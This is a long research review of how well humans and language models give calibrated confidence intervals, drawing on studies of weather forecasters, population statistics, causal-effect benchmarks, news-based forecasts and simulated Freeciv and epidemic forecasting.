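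To reach 95% coverage, the median person in the second group would have had to make every interval 17 times as wide. If errors were normally distributed, a factor of about 3.5 would have been enough. The required factor is larger because people are sometimes wildly wrong. In 5.5% of that group's answers, the error was more than ten times the width of the interval. People understandably resist giving intervals wide enough to allow for such errors. For example, widening an estimate of 200–260 million for the population of the United States by a factor of 17 gives a range from minus 280 million to 740 million.

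People also seem to know that their intervals are too narrow. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people gave 90% intervals and then estimated that far fewer, such as 50%, would contain the true value. According to McKenzie and colleagues, who also cite work by Soll and Klayman, such estimates consistently fall between the stated confidence level and the actual coverage. This suggests that people give narrower intervals than they believe they should, and still overestimate how often those intervals contain the true value.

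The trade-off may affect experts and novices differently. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) argue that people who know enough can find an answer that is both informative and likely to be correct, while people who know little have to choose between the two. In their experiments, people with little knowledge often gave the informative answer even though they lacked confidence in it, unless they could reply "don't know". On this account, expertise should improve coverage, and coverage should be worst where people know least. This may be what happened when students had to give intervals for IT quantities in the billions.

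Another explanation is that people estimate from too few cases. Suppose someone recalls four similar cases and uses their average as the centre of an estimate and their standard deviation as the spread. The spread of four cases is usually smaller than the spread of all such cases, and their average is uncertain. Even if the recalled cases and the true value come from the same normal distribution, a 90% interval built this way contains the true value only 71% of the time. With ten cases, coverage would be 83%.

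These figures depend on the number of cases, not on how much the cases differ. An expert who recalls four closely similar cases will give a narrower and better-centred interval than a novice who recalls four loosely similar ones, but both will have 71% coverage. Better centring and narrower intervals could therefore cancel out even if nobody was trying to be informative. Expertise would improve coverage only if it let people draw on more cases at once, or taught them to allow for having so few.

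Hansson, Juslin and Winman, in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, use this kind of sampling to explain why people are better at judging probabilities than at producing intervals. On average, the share of a small sample that falls inside a given range matches the population's, but the sample's spread is too small. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports that overconfidence almost vanished when people judged the probability that given intervals contained the truth instead of producing their own. The trade-off account can explain this too, since someone who only judges an interval cannot make it more informative.

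People's intervals have low coverage mainly because they are too narrow on average, in some tests only 40% as wide as they should be. With normal errors, that would reduce the coverage of a 90% interval to 49%. Random variation in width also lowers coverage, as it did for the towers whose stated spreads were right only on average, but it seems to matter less.

### Weather forecasters

Some experts do much better. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that American weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. The National Weather Service had issued rain probabilities to the public since 1965, but it gave temperatures as single numbers or ranges without probabilities, so Murphy and Winkler had to run experiments to test forecasters' temperature intervals.

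*The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1975) reports two of these experiments, in Denver and Milwaukee. While on duty, five forecasters gave 50% and 75% intervals for the coming high and low temperatures, up to 36 hours ahead. To build each interval, they first named a temperature that the outcome was equally likely to fall above or below, then split each half into two equally likely parts, and then split the outer parts again. For comparison, Murphy and Winkler computed intervals from the previous five years of local temperatures.

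| Office | Nominal level | Forecasters' coverage | Forecasters' average width | Average width from past temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | 50% | 45.5% | 6.2°F | 14.8°F |
| Denver | 75% | 73.5% | 11.7°F | 24.2°F |
| Milwaukee | 50% | 53.9% | 5.9°F | 14.5°F |
| Milwaukee | 75% | 79.4% | 10.1°F | 23.7°F |

The forecasters' intervals were less than half as wide as those based on past temperatures and had close to nominal coverage. The lower nominal levels do not explain the contrast with McKenzie's experts, because a 75% interval would have had only 30% coverage at a spread-error ratio of 0.33, which is about what the novices' answers on percentages imply.

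The use of probabilities in place of intervals does not explain it either. In the same experiments, four other forecasters received intervals of fixed width, 5°F and 9°F, around their central estimate and stated the probability that the temperature would fall inside. The two in Denver gave the 5°F interval an average probability of 60%, but the temperature fell inside it 46% of the time. They gave the 9°F interval an average of 80%, and the temperature fell inside it 66% of the time. The two in Milwaukee were overconfident by six or seven percentage points. Laboratory studies find the reverse, but with two forecasters per office, this result may reflect the individuals as much as the method.

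Feedback is more likely than expertise to improve coverage. A weather forecaster learns within a day or two how far off a temperature forecast was, and then makes another forecast of the same kind. After a few hundred forecasts, the forecaster can know from experience how often the temperature ends up more than five degrees from the estimate. McKenzie's participants faced forty unrelated questions, so they had no chance to learn this way. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* concludes that a large amount of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that people seldom get such practice.

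The experiments offer little direct evidence for this, however. Murphy and Winkler found no sign of learning between the first and second halves of each forecaster's record. The forecaster who seemed to do best, in Milwaukee, had the least experience, a year and a half, while the four in Denver had between 18 and 31 years (Murphy and Winkler, 1974, *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*). The forecasters may have learned what they needed earlier, from issuing rain probabilities, and eighteen months of daily forecasts is a good deal of practice. A proper test would have compared forecasters who learned the outcomes with others who did not. The method of successive splits may also have helped, since forecasters never had to name a 75% interval directly.

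### How far the analogy with language models goes

McKenzie's experts knew more than the novices about one subject, while a more capable language model tends to know more about nearly all of them. The experiment was designed to remove general differences between the two groups, but a small model and a large one differ in exactly that general way. A closer human parallel would compare more and less able people on the same questions. The professionals had higher coverage than the students on both sets of percentage questions, but the two groups differed in too many ways to tell why.

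The human evidence shows that greater accuracy can leave coverage almost unchanged and that narrow intervals can be well calibrated. It gives no strong reason to expect either result from a particular language model, because the causes may not apply to models. Models learn from text that people wrote, and often from human ratings in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. If the raters prefer narrow ranges, as Yaniv and Foster's participants did, a model could learn to give them even without a reputation to protect in conversation. The sampling explanation is harder to apply to models, because there is no particular reason to think that a model bases its estimates on a handful of recalled cases.

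A language model in ordinary use seldom gets feedback on its estimates, so its situation is closer to that of McKenzie's participants than to that of the Denver forecasters. Its developers can supply feedback during training, on far more outcomes than any forecaster sees in a career. It is unclear whether the benefit would extend to unfamiliar questions, because Murphy and Winkler tested their forecasters only on the temperatures they predicted for a living.

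## Do more capable models give better intervals for existing quantities?

Some quantities have a true value that nobody has published. For example, anyone with the right survey data can calculate the share of Germans who score extremely high on conscientiousness, but the figure probably wasn't in a language model's training data, so the model has to estimate it from related facts. These questions are useful for testing intervals because researchers can check the answers without waiting for an event to happen.

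Hobor and colleagues asked eleven models 400 of these questions, requesting an estimate and a 95% interval each time. They drew 100 questions from each of four datasets, which cover personality, health in the United States, health by country, and jobs and salaries. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach with 178 statistics about American health, company finance and the labour market. To create a statistic, a program picks up to three conditions at random, such as having diabetes and a certain level of mercury in the blood. It then computes an average, such as average weight, for the people in the dataset who meet those conditions. If the conditions shift the average by less than 5%, it discards the statistic. So many combinations are possible that few of the results are likely to have appeared in print.

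Each task in *CausalDS* gives the model a story and a table of simulated data, and the model writes and runs code to estimate, for example, how much irrigation increases soil erosion. The researchers know the true effect because they wrote the equations that generated the data. These tasks require statistical skill more than general knowledge.

### Larger and smaller models of one family

Every model that Hobor and colleagues tested was severely overconfident. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much it reasoned before answering. Within a model family, the larger model's intervals contained the true value more often.

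| Model | Median error | Coverage of 95% intervals | Implied spread-error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23–24% | 42.6% | 0.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90–93% | 9.5% | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 37–71% | 20.0% | 0.13 |
| Smaller GPT-5 model | 64–89% | 14.8% | 0.10 |

The errors are percentages of the true value, and their ranges span three levels of reasoning effort. In the last row, the range includes both GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano because the paper does not specify which model the coverage figure describes. The ratios are this report's own calculations from the coverage formula for normal errors, with 1.96 in place of 1.645 because the intervals are nominally 95%. By this calculation, Opus's intervals are less than a third as wide as they should be, and Haiku's are about a sixteenth as wide.

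This is a clear case of coverage rising with capability. Hobor and colleagues also report error, width and coverage for each model, and these figures suggest that the rise comes from greater accuracy. If errors were normally distributed, a median error of 90% and a ratio of 0.06 would mean that Haiku's intervals were typically about 32% as wide as the true value, and the same calculation gives about 38% for Opus. On these assumptions, Opus made errors a quarter of the size and gave intervals that were no narrower, so more of them contained the true value. If Opus had narrowed its intervals in proportion to its errors, its coverage would have been as low as Haiku's. The calculation is rough because it fits a single error distribution to everything from personality traits to salaries.

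Part of the gap may come from unit errors rather than poor calibration. A median error of 90% is very large for this kind of question. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model, did almost as badly, with median errors of 80% or more, yet GPT-4.1, an older model that does no extended reasoning, had a median error of 39%. A model would have errors close to 100% if it often answered 0.4 when it should have answered 40%. Hobor and colleagues don't mention such a problem, but Renda and colleagues had to leave the smallest model in their study, Llama 3.1 8B, out of most of their analysis because it got the units wrong. If Haiku made the same mistake, some of its misses are unrelated to how uncertain it was.

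The models' estimates were also systematically too low. On the American health questions, their median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40%. Hobor and colleagues think that models fall back on low figures when they are unsure. Such a bias lowers the ratios in the table, as it did for the towers.

The wording of the questions may have encouraged narrow intervals. The paper's example asks for "a 95% confidence interval", which in survey research usually accounts only for sampling error. A survey that found 40% among 500 people would report an interval of roughly 36% to 44%. A model could reasonably imitate such a report instead of giving an interval that reflects the uncertainty in its own estimate. Its intervals would then be about equally wide however accurate its estimates were, and only a more accurate model's intervals would often contain the true value. This explanation fits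 the pattern for Opus and Haiku rather well, though nobody seems to have tested it by changing the wording.

Haiku left a quarter of the questions unanswered and Opus fewer than 2%. If Haiku skipped mostly hard ones, the real gap in coverage is even larger.

### What a model's estimate is worth

Renda and colleagues asked the model for a whole probability distribution. The model chose a normal distribution, a log-normal (suited to positive quantities) or a beta (suited to proportions), and gave its parameters, which fix the centre and spread. Bayesian statisticians call such a distribution a prior because it expresses what someone believes before seeing any data.

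For comparison, Renda and colleagues imagined someone who knows nothing about the subject but can look at five random records from the relevant group. If the question is the average weight of adults with diabetes, and individual weights have a standard deviation of 20 kilograms, the average of five people's weights is typically off by about 9 kilograms (20 divided by the square root of 5). A model with errors of that size is as accurate as an estimate based on five patients' records.

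Most of the models had average errors at least this large, and some did significantly worse. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini came closer to the truth than the five records on 74% of the health questions, 51% of the finance questions and 37% of the labour questions. Against thirty records, its share fell to 38% for health and 9% for labour. It stayed at 51% for finance, perhaps because a few companies raise so much money that even thirty records give a poor average. *OpenEstimate* estimates that a model's prior is worth about five samples overall.

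That is little, but it helps when data are scarce. Renda and colleagues also used o4-mini's distribution as a prior and updated it with the five records. The result was closer to the truth than the five records alone about 70% of the time in all three fields. With thirty records, the prior still helped for finance and labour but made no difference for health.

They also divided each model's CRPS by that of the five-record baseline. Values above 1 mean that the model did worse than the baseline.

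| Model | Health | Finance | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 19.17 | 2.74 | 10.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.76 | 1.13 | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o | 1.86 | 1.10 | 3.31 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.65 | 1.04 | 2.50 |
| o3-mini | 1.35 | 0.99 | 3.17 |
| o4-mini | 1.17 | 1.01 | 2.42 |

Renda and colleagues present the CRPS as a measure of calibration and write that larger models and reasoning models tend to be better calibrated. The table can't establish that, because the CRPS can halve without any change in coverage, as it did for the tower models. The large gap between the two Llama models must be partly due to the smaller one's trouble with units.

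Their more direct checks show no consistent ranking of the models. One is in effect a PIT histogram with four bins. For every model, too many true values fell in the lowest bin, so the models tended to overestimate. On the finance questions, too many also fell in the highest bin, which suggests that the distributions were too narrow. Even the best models needed about three of their stated standard deviations on either side of the mean to capture 80% of the true values on these questions, while a calibrated normal forecast would need only 1.28. If the errors were normal, this would correspond to a spread-error ratio of 0.43, and a 95% interval would cover about 60% of the true values. On the labour questions, the distributions were too wide.

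The study therefore supports neither a steady rise in coverage nor constant coverage. It reports errors, stated spreads and calibration for the same models, which is the right kind of evidence, but its results depended more on the subject of the question than on the model. It had only five usable models, all from 2025 or earlier, so a modest trend would be hard to see.

### Confidence as a guide to accuracy

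A user can tell which of a model's estimates to trust only if the stated spread is larger on the questions where the error is larger. Average coverage doesn't measure this. Yaniv and Foster found that people's intervals usually have this property.

For each model, Renda and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the stated spread and the error. The spread was a good guide to the error on the health questions but often a poor one on finance and labour. They conclude that the link between accuracy and confidence is weak overall. The correlations differed more between subjects than between models, so there is no sign here that the better models' spreads are a better guide to their errors.

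Even the good result for health may partly reflect differences in units. The health dataset had fourteen basic quantities, such as weight and cholesterol, measured in different units. A quantity that runs into the hundreds will tend to have both a larger stated spread and a larger error than a proportion between 0 and 1, regardless of the model's ability. The labour dataset had only one basic quantity, a salary, so differences in units could not produce a correlation there. The paper does not report whether the correlations were adjusted for these differences.

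### More reasoning

Letting a model reason for longer before it answers can make it more capable at some tasks. Hobor and colleagues ran nine of their eleven models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, where those settings were available. In the pooled results, they found no trend in error size and no significant change in coverage as effort increased.

They did find a change in what they call "relative sharpness". The name is misleading, because it stands for the width of the interval divided by the estimate, so a higher value means a less sharp prediction. Relative sharpness rose with effort, which means that the models gave wider intervals after reasoning for longer. (It could also rise if the estimates became smaller, but there is no particular reason to suspect that.)

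When intervals are far too narrow, a little extra width captures few additional true values, which may explain why the wider intervals did not contain the truth more often. At 20% coverage, widening every interval by a tenth would raise coverage only to about 22%, a gain that could go undetected. Some models also answered fewer and easier questions at low effort, which would make those results look better than they should. The evidence suggests that longer reasoning makes models slightly more cautious, but not nearly cautious enough.

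The pooled figures hide differences between models. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium and 37% at high effort, while the errors of Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 hardly changed. Renda and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of o4-mini and found no meaningful effect on its accuracy, calibration or stated spread. Asking for the distribution in other ways, as five percentiles or as a mean and standard deviation, also had little effect.

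Letting some of the models search the web did not reliably help either. In a small experiment by Hobor and colleagues, searching more than doubled Claude Sonnet's median error and raised Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's error fell by about half, but on only 32 questions, and the difference was not statistically significant. Hobor and colleagues suggest that search results interfere with an accurate model's existing knowledge.

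### Too narrow or off-centre

*CausalDS* distinguishes narrow from off-centre intervals among the misses of twelve models, including more recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model took two exams three times. Only 39% of the resulting 2,231 usable 95% intervals for causal effects contained the true effect. If the errors were normally distributed, that would imply a spread-error ratio of 0.26, close to the figure for Opus 4.5 on population statistics.

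| Kind of miss | Number | Share of misses | Median widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well centred but too narrow | 984 | 72.5% | 2.7 times |
| Estimate itself off | 371 | 27.3% | 7.1 times |
| Interval not centred on the estimate | 3 | 0.2% | 2.0 times |

An interval counts as well centred here if the estimate and the midpoint both have a relative error of no more than 25%. This rule can pass estimates that are far off. In one task the true effect was −0.121, and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013. The estimate misses 86% of the effect, but its relative error on the benchmark is only about 9%, apparently because the benchmark divides by one plus the size of the effect instead of the effect alone. The miss is therefore classed as an interval that was too narrow. Eight leading models made the same error on every run because noisy measurements had flattened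 the relationship they were estimating. An interval 3.4 times as wide would have included the true effect, but the right remedy was a better estimate. Narrowness alone therefore probably explains fewer than 72.5% of the misses, even if it is still the most common problem.

The models' methods help explain both kinds of miss. In 95% of the failed numerical tasks, the model computed its interval with a standard formula or with a bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on many random resamples of the data. Successful attempts used the same methods about as often. These methods measure how much an estimate would vary between samples, but they do not account for a bias present in every resample or for the chance that the analyst chose the wrong statistical model.

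That choice can matter a great deal. In another task, the true effect was 0.42, and Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 on its three runs. The data contained almost no comparable treated and untreated cases, so the estimate depended on how the model adjusted for a factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. An interval that reflected this uncertainty would have had to span most of that range. On this task, six of the twelve models gave intervals that covered the true effect on some runs and missed it by a wide margin on others.

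Coverage varied widely between models. GLM 5.3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, covered the truth most often, and its well-centred intervals that missed would have had to be only 1.8 times as wide to include the truth. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B, a small model from Google, had the lowest coverage, and their well-centred intervals that missed would have had to be six to eight times as wide. GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded GPT-5.5, covered the truth 46% of the time and was the more accurate of the two, so both coverage and accuracy rose between these generations.

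Coverage did not simply follow overall performance, however. On the exam meant to resemble real studies, GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, but another model had the best coverage. This difference deserves little weight because each run had only seven of the relevant intervals. On the harder exam, Astra got the most yes-or-no decisions right but came fourth overall because of its intervals, a few of which missed by enormous distances. Its average interval score was 41.8, and counting only the best of its three runs on each task would have lowered it to 1.5.

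*CausalDS* reports error, width and coverage for the same intervals. Its results lean towards coverage rising with capability but don't settle the question. On the harder exam, models with smaller errors on single-number questions also tended to have better interval scores, and the published averages give a rank correlation of 0.85 across the twelve models. But the interval score depends on accuracy, and the overall score includes the interval score, so neither is an independent measure of capability to compare coverage against.

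### Noisier data

Each task in *CausalDS* uses one of several versions of the data. The clean version gives the exact values of every observable variable in a table. The noisier versions replace some variables with several imprecise readings and include a small extra sample with the true values, which the model can use to work out how the readings relate to them.

Coverage fell from 79% on the clean data to 29% on the noisiest. If the errors were normally distributed, this would correspond to a fall in the spread-error ratio from 0.64 to 0.19. The models did widen their intervals in response to the noise. Between the two noisiest versions, the median width of the intervals that missed roughly doubled, and the intervals that contained the truth widened even more. But the errors in their estimates evidently grew faster than the intervals did. Shifted estimates accounted for none of the 15 misses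 on the clean data and 39% of the misses on the noisiest.

If coverage falls as a task gets harder, it should rise with capability, because the same task is easier for a more capable model. This could explain the difference between Opus and Haiku. The comparison is confounded, though, because the noisier versions also contained more of the difficult types of task.

A smaller experiment removed that problem by giving two models, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 35B, the same ten tasks in three versions. Both did worse on the noisiest version, partly because their estimates were less accurate and partly because they more often failed to give a valid answer. On the clean data, neither model's 95% intervals contained any of the true causal effects, though there were very few to estimate.

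The same two models gave well-calibrated 90% intervals when tasks asked them to predict individual outcomes in rows of data they had not seen. Kimi's intervals covered between 88% and 90% of outcomes in all three versions of the data, and Qwen's covered 89.6% on the clean data, the only version where it gave valid intervals. This is probably because a model can check these intervals before submitting them. It can set aside some rows whose outcomes it knows, predict them, and measure how far off it was. It can't check an interval for a causal effect this way, because the data never show the true effect. The weather forecasters in Denver and Milwaukee had a similar advantage over McKenzie's experts.

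## Do more capable models give better intervals for future quantities?

Researchers can't check a language model's interval for next year's silver output until the year is over, and they rarely want to wait. Some instead ask about events that happened after the model's training data ended. Others simulate an invented world, show the model its history, and then run the simulation forward. Two studies from 2026, one of each kind, reached nearly opposite conclusions about capable models' intervals.

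### Questions from the news

Qin and Andriushchenko generated 1,000 questions from news articles, whose answers came out between September 2025 and January 2026. They tested 11 models whose training data ended before then. One question was about the size of the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply, which was 117.6 million ounces. The models gave 90% intervals in three settings: with the question alone, with a short background text, and with a tool that searched about 320,000 earlier news articles.

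No model reached 90% coverage. These are some of the results with the search tool:

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals | Spread-error ratio if errors were normal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 0.76 |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 0.60 |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 0.53 |

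Intervals from newer OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models generally covered more outcomes than those from their predecessors, and intervals from the leading proprietary models covered more than those from open-weight models. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that general capability translates at least partly into better calibration.

The two OpenAI models are an exception. GPT-5.1, the older model, had a clearly better interval score than GPT-5.4, although their coverage differed by only 0.7 percentage points. That gap is negligible, because with 1,000 questions each coverage figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Since both models missed about equally often, GPT-5.1 must have given narrower intervals or missed by less.

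The second possibility deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Qin and Andriushchenko compute the interval score on logarithms, so that a question about millions does not outweigh one about single digits. A miss then adds 20 times the logarithm of the factor by which the interval missed. GPT-5.4 missed on a quarter of the questions and had an average score of 7.32, which is only possible if its misses were off by a factor of about four on average. Intervals that were only slightly too narrow would not produce misses that large. Some answers were probably wrong by orders of magnitude, perhaps because the model mistook the units, and a few of these could decide which model has the better score.

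Some of the coverage may also come from recalling or looking up the answer. One of the paper's three sample questions asks how much climate finance rich countries agreed to provide each year by 2035, and another asks how many people died in the Air India crash of June 2025. Governments settled the first figure, $300 billion, in November 2024, and newspapers had reported the death toll of 260 by the summer of 2025. A model with access to such a number can give a very narrow interval and still be right. If more capable models find more of these answers, their coverage will rise even if their uncertainty estimates are no better.

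Coverage fell as the true values grew. Most models covered more than 80% of values between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and several covered less than half of the latter. Coverage also fell with the number of searches a model made before it answered, from about 86% after one round to 65% after five. Searching is unlikely to have caused this drop, because models search more when a question is hard, and a question that one search settles may require little forecasting.

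### Do models know when to widen an interval?

Qin and Andriushchenko found that every model gave wider intervals on questions where its midpoint was further from the truth. This suggests that the models adjust their intervals somewhat to the difficulty of the question. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers divided both the width and the error by the true value, which can make the two rise together even when the interval stays the same. Suppose a model answers "50 to 150" to two questions, and the true values are 100 and 1. After division, the width is 1 for the first question and 100 for the second, and the error is 0 for the first and 99 for the second.

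More reasoning helped some models. In the setting with background text, coverage changed as follows:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |

Opus 4.5 gained seven points and its interval score also improved, a clearer benefit than Hobor and colleagues found for existing quantities. GPT-5.1's changes are small enough to be noise. Access to news articles helped the weaker models most. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 had lower coverage with the search tool than at any level of effort with the background text alone. They may have narrowed their intervals by more than the articles improved their estimates, but the paper doesn't report widths and errors in a form that would show whether they did.

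The wording of the prompt affects coverage about as much as the choice of model. When the prompt asked for an interval without naming a probability, GPT-5.4's coverage dropped from 75% to 68%, the same as Sonnet 4.5's with the usual prompt. Opus 4.6's coverage fell by a similar amount.

Three models also gave 80% and 95% intervals, and their coverage fell further short at higher nominal levels. If errors were normally distributed and the spread-error ratio were fixed at 0.7, the shortfall would shrink from 17 points at the 80% level to 12 at 95%. So either the models widen their intervals too little when asked for more certainty, or their errors include more extreme cases than a normal distribution would produce. Misses by a factor of four suggest the second explanation.

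### A simulated world

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) reports that more capable models can make worse forecasts. Its main test uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations found cities, raise money, discover technologies and fight wars. The computer plays all sides. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the test. A model reads a report of about 300 lines on the state of a game at turn 60, including the history of each civilisation's treasury, cities and territory. It forecasts these quantities between 30 and 210 turns ahead, giving the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles for each. Because the games are new, no model can have seen the outcomes in training.

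Merrill and colleagues ranked 28 models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's composite of many benchmarks, and by their average CRPS, the score for a whole distribution. They report the correlation between the two rankings, signed so that a positive value means more capable models forecast better. It was +0.67 at 30 turns and −0.42 at 210 turns.

The long-range forecasts were also poor in absolute terms. Lee and colleagues divide the CRPS by a fixed range for each quantity, such as 2,000 coins for a treasury. The average score for nine selected models rose from 0.13 at 30 turns to 0.64 at 210. Spreading the probability evenly over the range would score at most 0.33 on any outcome inside it. There is no useful human comparison yet. Collectively, ten volunteers who answered 24 of the questions did about as well as an even spread.

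The reversal depends on the quantity:

| Quantity | Correlation with capability at 210 turns |
|---|---|
| Treasury | −0.46 |
| Territory | −0.36 |
| Population | −0.12 |
| Number of cities | −0.10 |
| Overall score | +0.12 |
| Number of technologies | +0.22 |

Merrill and colleagues point out that the four negative values belong to quantities that can collapse. The treasury fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of cases, and the next three declined in 35–48% of cases. A civilisation's count of technologies can't fall. The pattern fits their explanation, but only the treasury result is statistically significant on its own. Without it, the correlation at 210 turns shrinks to −0.26, which could be chance.

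The confidence interval for the main result, from −0.72 to −0.02, is also too narrow because it accounts for variation in the choice of models but not in the choice of games. There were only 11 games, and outcomes within a game are related, since a war that ruins one civilisation usually affects its neighbours. The choice of models seems to matter little. The correlation was −0.68 when only the most capable model from each release was included, and −0.80 among OpenAI's ten models on the four quantities that can collapse.

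### How a high 90th percentile spoils the score

The CRPS of a five-quantile forecast is roughly an average of the penalties for each quantile, called pinball losses. For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 times the shortfall if the outcome is higher than the forecast, and 0.1 times the excess if it is lower. The penalty per coin is therefore nine times larger for aiming too low than for aiming too high, which is right for a value that the outcome should exceed only one time in ten. But a forecast can be too high by any amount, so the penalty for aiming too high has no upper limit.

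In one of the game reports, the Afghani civilisation had 279 coins at turn 60, up from 249 five turns earlier. Suppose one forecaster sets the 90th percentile by adding 30 coins every five turns, and another by assuming 12% growth every five turns. The second forecaster's estimate soon rises well above the first's.

| 90th percentile based on | 30 turns ahead | 210 turns ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A straight line | 459 | 1,539 |
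| Steady growth | 551 | 32,600 |

Over 30 turns, the growth forecast is only slightly higher than the straight-line forecast. If growth continues and the treasury reaches 560, the forecaster who spotted the trend does better, with a penalty of 8 compared with 91 for the straight line.

For a forecast over 210 turns, suppose a war leaves the treasury with 100 coins. The straight-line forecast then receives a penalty of about 144, and the growth forecast receives 3,250. If the treasury instead grows to 5,000 coins, the growth forecast does better, with a penalty of 2,760 against 3,115 for the straight line. It would take almost nine such successes to make up for one collapse.

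The models' results follow this pattern. The correlation between capability and performance on the 90th percentile alone fell from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210, while the correlation for the 10th percentile hardly changed. Merrill and colleagues conclude that more capable models recognise growth more reliably and raise the top of their distributions to match, but leave the bottom unchanged.

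This is a different failure from the narrow intervals in the earlier studies. On the quantities that can collapse, more capable models made less sharp predictions, with a wider gap between their 10th and 90th percentiles (a correlation of +0.73 at 210 turns). Their 90th percentiles were also somewhat better calibrated. On average across all the models, 61% of outcomes fell below the stated 90th percentile, when 90% should have, and more capable models came closer to 90%. But more capable models still had worse scores, so judging them by this coverage figure alone would give the false impression that capability helps.

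These results are compatible because the models' intervals were too narrow in some cases and too wide in others. Their 90th percentile was too low for 39% of outcomes, but in other cases it was far too high. Only 17% of outcomes fell between the median and the 90th percentile, compared with the 40% expected from calibrated forecasts. Doubling every interval would correct the tower models but not these, because it would also raise the forecasts that were already far too high.

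The lower end of the intervals was no better. Lee and colleagues report that at the longest horizons, about half of the treasuries ended below the stated 10th percentile. By this measure, more capable models were no better at allowing for a collapse.

### Epidemics and straight lines

A strategy game is too complex to show what causes the reversal, so Merrill and colleagues generated simpler data. They simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model that moves people from susceptible to infected to recovered. New infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission by 30–70%. They gave the language models the numbers for the first 60 days, without indicating what they represented, and asked for forecasts up to 210 days ahead. The correlation between capability and performance was −0.62.

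In a second set of series, values rose linearly before a similar drop, and the correlation was +0.61, or +0.70 when the drop was permanent. A drop alone therefore does not put capable models at a disadvantage. The growth before it must also be fast enough for an extrapolation to overshoot by a wide margin. An epidemic that doubles every week would grow a billionfold in 210 days, but none of the simulated populations exceeded a million people.

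The experiment has no series that grows exponentially and keeps growing. Such a series would show whether the capable models' high forecasts are an advantage when growth lasts, though Merrill and colleagues argue that it would add nothing. Growth never lasted in the simulated epidemics, so allowing for continued growth always made a model's forecasts worse. How badly capable models do on a mixture of series must depend on how often growth stops.

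### Model size and post-training

More capable models tend to be newer, larger and more heavily trained as assistants, and a comparison across companies can't separate these factors. Merrill and colleagues therefore tested four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion or 405 billion parameters, before and after post-training. Base models follow instructions poorly, so the researchers gave each model the numbers and let it continue the series ten times, then computed the CRPS from the ten continuations. They used 100 epidemics and 100 straight-line series. These are the results at 210 steps:

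| Llama 3.1 version | Median CRPS, epidemics | Trimmed mean CRPS, epidemics | Median CRPS, straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, base | 190 | 3,100 | 5.3 |
| 70B, post-trained | 230 | 1.1 million | 6.4 |
| 405B, base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.4 |
| 405B, post-trained | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 |

The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest tenths of the series. Even so, the largest value is several million times the world's population.

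Both size and post-training made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them much worse than either did alone. In the smaller model, post-training barely changed the typical forecast but multiplied the CRPS by ten or more on 41% of the epidemics. In the larger model, this happened on 63% of them, and the typical forecast also got worse. At 16 steps ahead, there was no clear effect. Neither change had much effect on forecasts of the straight lines.

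This comparison is the study's best evidence that capability, or something that comes with it, causes the failure, because the researchers changed size and training directly. However, it covers only one family of models from 2024. Meta's post-training also combines several steps, including instruction tuning and learning from human ratings, and the comparison can't show which is responsible. The same models might not fail this way if they had to state quantiles, because a model has no chance to stop and reconsider once a continuation starts to explode.

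### Measles, influenza and prices

The reversal also appeared in real data when the models saw only unlabelled numbers. The correlation was −0.54 for COVID-19 cases in 60 countries, −0.67 for house prices in 19 American cities three years after December 2005, and −0.59 for prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these cases because the growth was known to have ended, so the results can't show how often models would fail in ordinary use. They treat the hyperinflation and housing results only as indications of the correlation's direction, because those datasets contain just 12 and 19 series.

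Measles is a fairer test. The researchers took every usable season in every American state from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine, which gave 1,339 series. The models saw 12 weeks of rising cases. The correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead, crossed zero at about eight weeks, and was −0.42 at 16 weeks.

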